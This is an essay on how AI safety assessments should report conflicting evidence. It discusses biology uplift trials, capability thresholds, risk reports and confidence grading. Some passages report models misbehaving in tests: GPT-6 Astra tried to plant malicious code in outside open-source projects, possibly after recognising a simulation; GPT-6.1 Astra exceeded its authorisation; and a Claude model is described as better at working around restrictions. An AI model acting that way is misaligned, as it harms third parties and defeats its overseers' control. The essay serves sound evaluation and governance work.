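# How safety assessments should report conflicting evidence about a system's capability and harm

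## How evidence about capability and harm comes to conflict

In a safety assessment, a developer, regulator or independent body sets out what harm a product could do and whether it is fit for use. Medicines agencies, aviation authorities and food safety bodies have written them for decades. Companies that build large AI models now write them too, usually when they release a new model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also publish findings.

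The evidence behind a safety assessment can support conflicting conclusions. An AI model may outscore virologists on written questions about viruses, yet give beginners little or no help in a laboratory experiment. The assessor can give a yes-or-no verdict, such as "safe to deploy", or report the conflict and let readers weigh it. Regulators, engineers and scientists have developed different ways of handling such conflicts, and AI developers are now choosing among them.

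### High scores and a weak trial in biology

The risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, described it in a February post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions relied on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of capability that call for stricter safeguards. The company's models clearly approached some of these thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. Claude models now pass most of the biology tests that Anthropic can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but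 conceded that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had looked for better evidence and supported a wet-lab trial, in which people handle physical materials at a bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results six days before Anthropic's post. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with the ordinary internet and no AI tools. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the construction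 of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and stocked the laboratory with some reagents that nobody needed as well as those the tasks required.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their main measure. AI made no detectable difference on that measure. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

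Other results favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Because so few people had finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

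That interval is consistent with both readings of the trial. A multiplier of 1, which would mean no effect, is well inside the range, and so is 2.5, which would mean that a novice with a chatbot is two and a half times as likely to succeed. The model's estimated probability of some positive effect is 85.5%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Officials can therefore correctly report either that the largest public trial of its kind found no significant difference or that it could not rule out a doubling, depending on whether they want reassurance or are worried. Whether a doubling matters depends on factors outside the trial, chiefly how many people would make the attempt and how much damage one success would do.

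The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and practised forecasters had separately predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is still informative, because the upper end of the pooled interval makes a tripling at a typical task unlikely for those models and users.

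The result applies only to the models the participants used, which is a serious limitation. The participants started in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, AI companies had newer models in use. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Anthropic concludes more generally that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Assessors therefore tend to have only quick, unrealistic tests of the newest models, because the slower, realistic tests cover older ones.

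### What the different tests measure

Some evidence about capability and harm appears to conflict only because the tests measured different things. Capability is what a system can do when testers push it to perform as well as possible, and a recent cybersecurity test mainly measured this. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Those conditions made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. But AISI also noted that a larger budget or a human steering the model could have improved performance, so the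 test may also understate what the models can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but in the same post urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Propensity is what a system tends to do without anyone asking it to. A model that can break into a network might never try unasked, and a much weaker model might try often and fail.

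Uplift is how much a system improves a person's performance on a task compared with the tools they already had. Hong and colleagues measured it against a control group that had search engines and videos but no AI. Anthropic measures its model's biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. Either baseline will normally give a larger figure than a comparison with the AI models already on sale, so two uplift figures can differ even when assessors agree about the model.

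Safeguards, such as filters, access limits and monitoring, lower the chance or size of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. The wet-lab trial ran without classifiers, so it does not directly measure the residual risk of a product that has them. A system can have both a high capability score and a low residual risk if its safeguards work. If they fail, or if a thief copies the model and removes them, the capability score becomes more relevant than the estimate of residual risk.

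AI developers report evidence about capability and harm in two main kinds of document. A system card is published with an AI model and describes the model's test results and safeguards. A risk report is published periodically and gives the developer's overall judgement of the risk from its models. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and it publishes a system card with each major release to explain how the new model changes its assessment of the risk.

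### Evidence, judgement and decision

An assessor who writes a report of either kind states the evidence, judges how large the risk is, and justifies a decision. These are separate tasks, and established risk management keeps similar ones apart. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in distinguishing risk analysis from risk evaluation. In risk analysis, the assessor gathers information and works out likelihood and consequences. In risk evaluation, the assessor compares the result with criteria set beforehand and determines whether the risk is acceptable. Mitigation comes after both. The paper adds that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which makes it harder to move from analysis to evaluation than it is for a medical device, for example.

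Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how loosely evidence, thresholds and judgments of risk can be connected. A model reaches one of the company's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical and biological weapons. The evidence included a trial in which the model improved people's protocols for a difficult but published virus, and reports from specialists that it was strong at synthesising the published literature. From this, Anthropic judged that the model might save even experts substantial time, but wrote that it was hard to be confident about whether the model passed the threshold. It still decided to apply real-time classifiers and access controls, and judged that with these in place the catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible".

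One reader could accept every test result and still think the developer's judgement too relaxed, while another could accept the judgement but want a different decision. If the developer doesn't separate results, judgement and decision, neither reader can find the point of disagreement. The separation matters more as systems approach the maximum score on tests. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objective evaluations, so the company relies on noisy trends and reports from its own staff. The assessment then depends more on judgement, and readers have fewer ways to check it.

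### Four kinds of conflict

The conflicts that reach a safety assessment come in four kinds, and more testing helps with some of them far more than with others.

Sometimes two measures disagree. In the same month as the wet-lab trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a study of novices who worked on biology problems at a computer. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher for those with access to language models than for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On several standard test sets, the assisted novices came close to human experts or passed them. These results need not contradict the laboratory trial's 5.2% against 6.6%, because a person can use a chatbot to answer a question about a cell culture and still contaminate the dish. The computer study's estimate is much more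 precise, but it measures something further from the harm than the laboratory trial does. An assessor who reports only one of the two studies ought to disclose that choice.

Different test conditions can also produce different results. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) describes AISI's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. The AISI team tested the model in simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. The team had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project outside the exercise in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which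 the team tested on fewer scenarios.

OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one simulation of 54,218 tasks, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both rankings may well be right, because a model can behave better across a broad set of tasks but worse when every permitted way to complete a task has failed, which is the situation AISI built its scenarios to explore.

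Small changes to the set-up also had a large effect on the rate. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs; after the AISI team added one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Souly and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour, and they acknowledge that the model may have acted differently because it recognised a simulation. AISI has explained elsewhere that it switches filters off to measure a model's underlying capabilities, under conditions that do not reflect how the public uses these systems. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Assessments can mostly resolve conflicts of this kind by reporting each rate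 with the conditions under which it was measured, since the rate alone will mislead some readers.

Assessors may also interpret the same result differently, as has happened with the wet-lab trial. Hong and colleagues offered tacit knowledge as one explanation for their weak result. Many biologists think laboratory work depends on this know-how, which comes from practice and is hard to convey in text. Hong and colleagues also observed that the models often proposed wrong sequences and reagents. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

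How long the trial's reassuring result holds depends on why the novices failed. It should hold for some time if they lacked manual skill, but if they failed because of bad advice, it became less reliable when the next models came out. Better advice does not prove that novices would now succeed; showing that would require a new trial. Still, an assessor who cites the 2025 result in support of a 2026 model is relying on one of these explanations, whether or not the assessment says so.

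Finally, assessors can agree about the facts and weigh benefit and harm differently. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The same skill helps defenders repair those flaws, so the company gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The company noted that its policy had not required it to restrict access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026, with classifiers to block attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the models, dates and safeguards all differ, and the companies may have decided differently partly because they had different evidence. But no further test of either model would establish how much extra risk of attack is acceptable in exchange for faster repair, because that is a question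 of values. An assessor who presents the answer as a test result hides this value judgment from people who might object to it.

### When both findings are true

The system card for Mythos Preview also contains two statements that appear to conflict but fit none of these kinds. Both concern alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures, but it also put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces a blunter passage of the card, which describes the model as the best-aligned Anthropic has released "by a significant margin" and as likely posing "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any of them.

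Anthropic's explanation is that misaligned actions have become rarer, but the model can do more harm through them. Because the model is skilled in cybersecurity, its rare lapses can be very concerning. In a separate risk report on the model, Anthropic says that people give it more autonomy than any earlier model and that its skills make it better at working around restrictions. The company compares it to a mountaineering guide whose greater skill leads to being hired for more dangerous climbs.

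A model's propensity score can fall while its risk rises, and both figures can be correct. As an invented example, suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but each lapse does three times the damage because the model is more capable, and people give it twice as many tasks. Expected damage is then 0.5 × 3 × 2, or three times what it was.

No amount of further testing would show that one of these two statements is right and the other wrong, and an assessor who averaged them into "about as safe as before" would be wrong about both. Readers need an explanation of how the two are linked, which Anthropic supplied. The low overall rating was also provisional. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting increased uncertainty in the system card for two later models, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

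### Five positions and what divides them

There are five main positions on what an assessor should do with conflicting evidence. The most direct is that the assessment should give a clear verdict based on a threshold the assessor set in advance. A second is that assessors should grade likelihood (how probable an outcome is) separately from confidence (how well founded that judgement is, given the quality and agreement of the evidence). A third is to use a safety case, as engineers in hazardous industries do. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and here it would include a list of specific reasons to doubt it. A fourth is that assessors should publish their dissent, so that readers learn who disagreed with the conclusion and why. The fifth starts from deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model,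 the probabilities or the value of outcomes. It replaces the single forecast with advice on what to do under each of several possibilities.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the evidence must be settled before anyone acts. Anthropic's experience in biology supports both sides. The company applied its safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold, which suggests that a careful developer can act before the question is settled. But it also found that few others were persuaded while the question remained open, and a regulator who must defend a decision in court may be in an even weaker position.

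Experiments are needed to find out how readers interpret stated uncertainty. A minister who reads "1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62" may understand it as intended, or may remember only the part of the range that supports current policy. If most readers remember selectively, a report that carefully states its uncertainty could leave them worse informed than one that leaves it out.

People also disagree about which error is worse. A false alarm does real but thinly spread harm by keeping a useful system from patients, programmers and network defenders. False reassurance about a biological weapon could lead to a great many deaths at once. People who have false reassurance in mind will want doubt to count more heavily as a reason for restraint than people who have watched regulators delay useful products.

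A developer with a model to sell can cite unsettled evidence as a reason to proceed, and its opponents can cite the same evidence as a reason to stop. The developer also usually chooses the tests, pays for them and writes the report. A firm verdict prevents both sides from exploiting the ambiguity, but it also gives the developer a reason to distort the verdict itself.

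## The case for a clear verdict tied to a threshold

A safety assessment usually comes before a decision with only a few possible outcomes: a developer releases a model, restricts it or holds it back. Someone has to convert the evidence into one of these. Supporters of a clear verdict want the assessors to do this in the report, because otherwise an executive or an official will do it later, possibly without writing down the reasons.

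Supporters of a clear verdict also want developers to set the standard before the results come in. A company that has said which level of capability calls for stricter safeguards cannot easily raise that level once it has a finished model and a launch date. Outsiders can also check a clear verdict afterwards. A claim that a model cannot significantly help a novice make a weapon may turn out to be false, but a statement that the evidence is mixed and needs further study is compatible with almost any outcome. Finally, a writer under commercial pressure can qualify an alarming paragraph until it alarms nobody, but has little room to soften a statement that the model has crossed a threshold.

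### How an if-then threshold works

Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, for risks that did not yet exist. The policy relied on what Anthropic calls conditional, or if-then, commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. This let the company commit to safeguards without predicting when dangerous models would arrive.

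Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to work this way. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2, which covered ordinary misuse and opportunistic theft. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (its numerical parameters).

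Anthropic put the burden of proof on its staff to show that a model was below the threshold. They had to map the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out those skills, even from a version without safety training. They also had to forecast whether further work on the model would change the results before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough.

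If a model could not be shown to be safely below the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. Under this precautionary rule, conflicting evidence always leads to the stricter safeguards. For example, they apply when a model has high scores on written tests and a weak laboratory trial, because those results do not together show that it is safely below the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period protecting models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold, because it could not rule out the risk.

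Under the policy, if the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing, and it would not train comparable or stronger models until the security standard was in place. The company thought it would rarely need to take these further steps.

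Anthropic fixed the thresholds and the safeguards in advance, but not the tests. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or prove too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. That was probably sensible, but it weakens the claim that nobody can soften a verdict, since an assessor who must write "crossed" or "not crossed" can still interpret the evidence generously.

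OpenAI adopted a broadly similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, within a few months of Anthropic's. The April 2025 version has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage from inside the company.

### Acting before the evidence is in

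Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but had warned that the next ones might. The new measures included classifiers aimed at a narrow class of weapons-related material, rewards for people who found ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights. The drawbacks were moderate. The safeguards required some extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

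The timing supports the case for precautionary verdicts. Hong and colleagues did not publish their inconclusive wet-lab results until the following February. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have sold the model for nine months under weaker protections and still had no answer. The company also says the policy led it to build better classifiers. That is its own account, but other developers have since introduced similar ones.

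OpenAI has applied the same kind of precaution to cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without having established that it was, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold. The company restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began the wider release two days later.

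The doubt had practical consequences in August, more than three weeks before OpenAI settled the classification. The classification affected the terms of the model's release but did not decide whether OpenAI would release it, so a reader who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to sell" would have been mistaken. A report therefore needs to state the residual risk alongside its verdict on capability.

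OpenAI's next decision depended on a different kind of evidence. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This finding concerns propensity, which a capability threshold does not measure. A developer that relied only on capability verdicts could have found GPT-6.1 Astra no more skilled than its predecessor and released it on the same terms.

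### When a disagreement changes the decision

Whether acting on a "cannot rule out" verdict is an overreaction to weak evidence depends on how burdensome the safeguard is and how large the harm could be.

Suppose that a safeguard costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and that an assessor puts the probability of the loss at *p*. Going without the safeguard costs *p* × *L* on average, while having it costs *c* whatever happens. The safeguard is worth its price when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently:

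*p* > *c* / *L*

The ratio *c*/*L* is a cut-off. An assessor whose probability is above it should favour the safeguard, however far above it the probability lies.

Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million, and one assessor puts the probability of the loss at 1% while another puts it at 10%.

| Loss if it happens (*L*) | Cut-off (*c*/*L*) | Assessor at 1% | Assessor at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.05% | Add the safeguard | Add the safeguard |
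| $1 billion | 5% | Do without | Add the safeguard |
| $100 million | 50% | Do without | Do without |

With a loss of $100 billion, both assessors' estimates are far above the cut-off, so the right decision is the same whichever estimate is better. With a loss of $1 billion, the cut-off falls between their estimates, and they would make different decisions. The more cautious assessor expects to save $100 million by spending $50 million, while the other expects to save only $10 million. At this cost, their disagreement affects the decision only if the loss is between $500 million and $5 billion. Outside that range, a report can give a firm recommendation and print both estimates.

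The cost of the safeguard also changes the cut-off. If the loss stays at $100 billion but the $50 million safeguard is replaced by a delay to the whole model that costs $5 billion, the cut-off rises to 5%. The assessors then disagree again, though neither has learned anything new about the danger. The precautionary rule is therefore easy to defend when the required safeguard is a classifier and much harder when it is a pause. "Cannot rule out" also leaves out how likely the disaster is. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster has not ruled it out, yet 1% is twenty times the cut-off in the table's first row and a fifth of the cut-off in the second.

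Nobody can calculate the real cut-off precisely. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that it was not feasible to make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route or about the expected damage. The company instead used a qualitative standard, which was to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. The formula also assumes that the safeguard prevents all of the expected loss. If it prevents only half, the cut-off doubles. The formula also treats a small chance of mass death as equivalent to a guaranteed expense of the same average size, and many people would reject that and prefer a lower cut-off. Still, rough figures are often enough. With a cut-off of 0.05%, the assessor who put the risk at 1% would have to be overestimating it twentyfold before the recommendation changed.

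### A model that fell short of the threshold

Anthropic's June 2026 system card is a harder test for a clear verdict. It covers one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. By then, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and Anthropic treated the model as having reached it. CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model, instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists, to develop and deploy such a weapon from start to finish.

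Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. In the same summary, it wrote that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a planning exercise with a benign aim, defending a crop against an engineered disease. Anthropic formed six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist who held a doctorate with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The teams had 16 hours for work that independent graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However,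 the sample was small and every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how large that advantage would have been without it.

Other results suggested the model was less capable. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan free of critical gaps. Expert reviewers found that the model recombined published knowledge well but seldom offered anything they considered new. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. It also gave less weight to strong results on short evaluations because, in its experience, AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. That may be right, but the threshold did not specify how much less weight to give those results, so a different assessor could have given them more and reached the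 opposite verdict.

The two statements in the summary are compatible, because helping an expert team is different from replacing its scarcest member. "Not crossed" means that, in Anthropic's judgement, a team without a world-leading specialist still could not rely on the model to replace one. A government worried about foreign weapons programmes would learn more from the statement about uplift, and from Anthropic's judgement that the model could probably speed up such teams and materially improve their chances. Anthropic also wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, although it did not think such states were making this a priority. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and significantly uncertain.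 A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed this and might have assumed that little had changed since the previous model.

The word "threshold" also caused some confusion. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that models of this class had reached a threshold at which they present significant risks, apparently using the word in its everyday sense.

The wording of the threshold mattered as well. Under the 2025 policy, a model met the higher weapons threshold if it could substantially uplift state programmes that had moderate resources and their own expert teams, for example by substantially accelerating existing processes. What Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5 in June 2026 comes close to that description. By then, however, the threshold was whether the model could substitute for a rare specialist. Anthropic last revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the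 card, saying the new wording tracked the threat more closely. There is a case for the change, since many useful research tools speed up experts. But part of the argument for verdicts is that the developer cannot change the threshold once it has a model to sell, and Anthropic was free to do so.

The verdict probably made little difference to the safeguards on the public product. If the model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's policy would have called for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Anthropic did much of this anyway by giving Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research and send those requests to a weaker model. Crossing CB-2 would also have triggered an industry-wide recommendation for security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic had not committed to that standard in either case and kept its existing security.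 In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

### Why a costly trigger can distort the verdict

An if-then rule gives the developer a reason to avoid finding that its condition has been met. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe this problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis of the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy. They explain that the higher thresholds in the old policy would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. The public could then have got a misleading picture of the risk. This problem was one of Anthropic's own reasons for the rewrite, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it,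 has defended the company's reasoning at length.

The cut-off formula shows how strong the incentive could be. A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard but bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, because most of the victims are outside the company. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion and the company 1% of that, or $1 billion, in lawsuits and lost business. A $50 million safeguard is then worth its cost to society if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%, but to the company only if it is above 5%. An assessor who puts the probability at 1% should recommend the safeguard if acting for society but reject it if acting for the company. If the response is instead a pause that costs $5 billion, the company's cut-off is 500%, so no probability could justify the pause on commercial grounds alone.

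Anthropic's record is consistent with this reasoning but does not prove it. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards early, while still unsure that it needed them, and says it could do so at reasonable cost. For higher levels, it concluded that the strong protections it had outlined might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It considered defining those levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A less scrupulous developer could declare a threshold crossed and require only a safeguard that is easy to meet. The sources do not show that Anthropic ever suppressed a finding, but outsiders would have had difficulty detecting it because the company ran most of the tests and made the judgement.

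From its second version, the old policy also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that using this clause would have created its own perverse incentive for the company to argue that its model added little to the danger even when it added a good deal.

### From thresholds to risk reports

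Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, kept capability thresholds but removed most of the automatic consequences of crossing them. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer implies that it will stop if it cannot keep the risk acceptable. The reasons for the change included the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds and competition, since a company that paused alone might lose the lead to less careful rivals.

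Risk reports took over some of the thresholds' role. In each report, Anthropic commits to describing the evidence on its models' capabilities and behaviour, estimating the residual risk for each type of threat, and discussing whether a model has crossed the relevant thresholds. It must also give an overall assessment and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because competitors' models already exist. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic is required to have outside experts review a report only in limited circumstances.

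This arrangement is attractive because a company that can report a high risk without having to shut down a product has less reason to understate the risk. It still has some reason to do so, because customers, investors and regulators also read these reports.

Critics reply that the verdict had force because the company would have had to sacrifice something to act on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those abandoned, and treats the change as a question of whether anyone can trust the company's promises. Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and it might have moved governments to act. They doubt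 that governments would react the same way to a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and then defends deployment.

Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. Their argument is persuasive about Anthropic's own conduct but less so about other companies. Many of those companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that they may now drop their commitments without adopting risk reports in exchange.

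Some binding triggers remain. Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has made a similar promise if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot match. The threshold for "highly capable" is roughly the point at which AI could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it has been difficult to make measurable.

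A developer can also stop without any such trigger, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders could not have predicted that decision from a published capability threshold, and if OpenAI had gone ahead, they could not have pointed to a broken commitment.

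## The case for grading likelihood and confidence separately

Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's verdict alone, that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, how close the decision was or how much evidence supported it. Supporters of graded reporting want assessors to keep giving a judgement, but to state separately how likely the outcome is and how confident they are in that estimate.

Someone who has tossed an ordinary coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone holding a bent coin may also say 50%, because they don't know which side the bend favours. The likelihood is the same, but ten more tosses could change the estimate for the bent coin a lot and would hardly change the estimate for the ordinary one.

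### What confidence adds to a decision

The cut-off rule (*p* > *c*/*L*) has no term for confidence. Under it, an assessor who puts the probability of a loss below the cut-off should do without the safeguard, however little evidence supports that estimate. That is correct if the decision is final and nobody can learn anything more, but developers can usually run another test or revisit the decision later.

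In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Two assessors put that probability at 3%. The first has plenty of evidence and does not expect the estimate to change much. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the true probability is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 21%, which also averages 3%. Without further evidence, both would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $30 million.

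Now suppose a test would reveal the true figure. The second assessor would buy the safeguard if the test showed 21% and skip it if the test showed 1%, for an average cost of:

0.1 × $50 million + 0.9 × $10 million = $14 million

The test therefore saves the second assessor $16 million on average and is worth running at any price below that. It is worth nothing to the first assessor because it could not change their decision. A report that gave only the 3% would not show this difference.

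### The IPCC's grid and its probability bands

The best-known grading system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure for the panel's author teams.

A team first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then grades the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team gives either a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, or a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports the two grades without a level of confidence. If only one grade is at the top of its scale, the team assigns a level of confidence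 where it can. No formula converts the two grades into a level of confidence, though confidence should rise with both.

If the team can also estimate a probability from observations, models or expert judgement, it may express this in one of seven terms, such as "likely" for 66% to 100%. It must also explain in the chapter how it weighed the evidence, in what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account.

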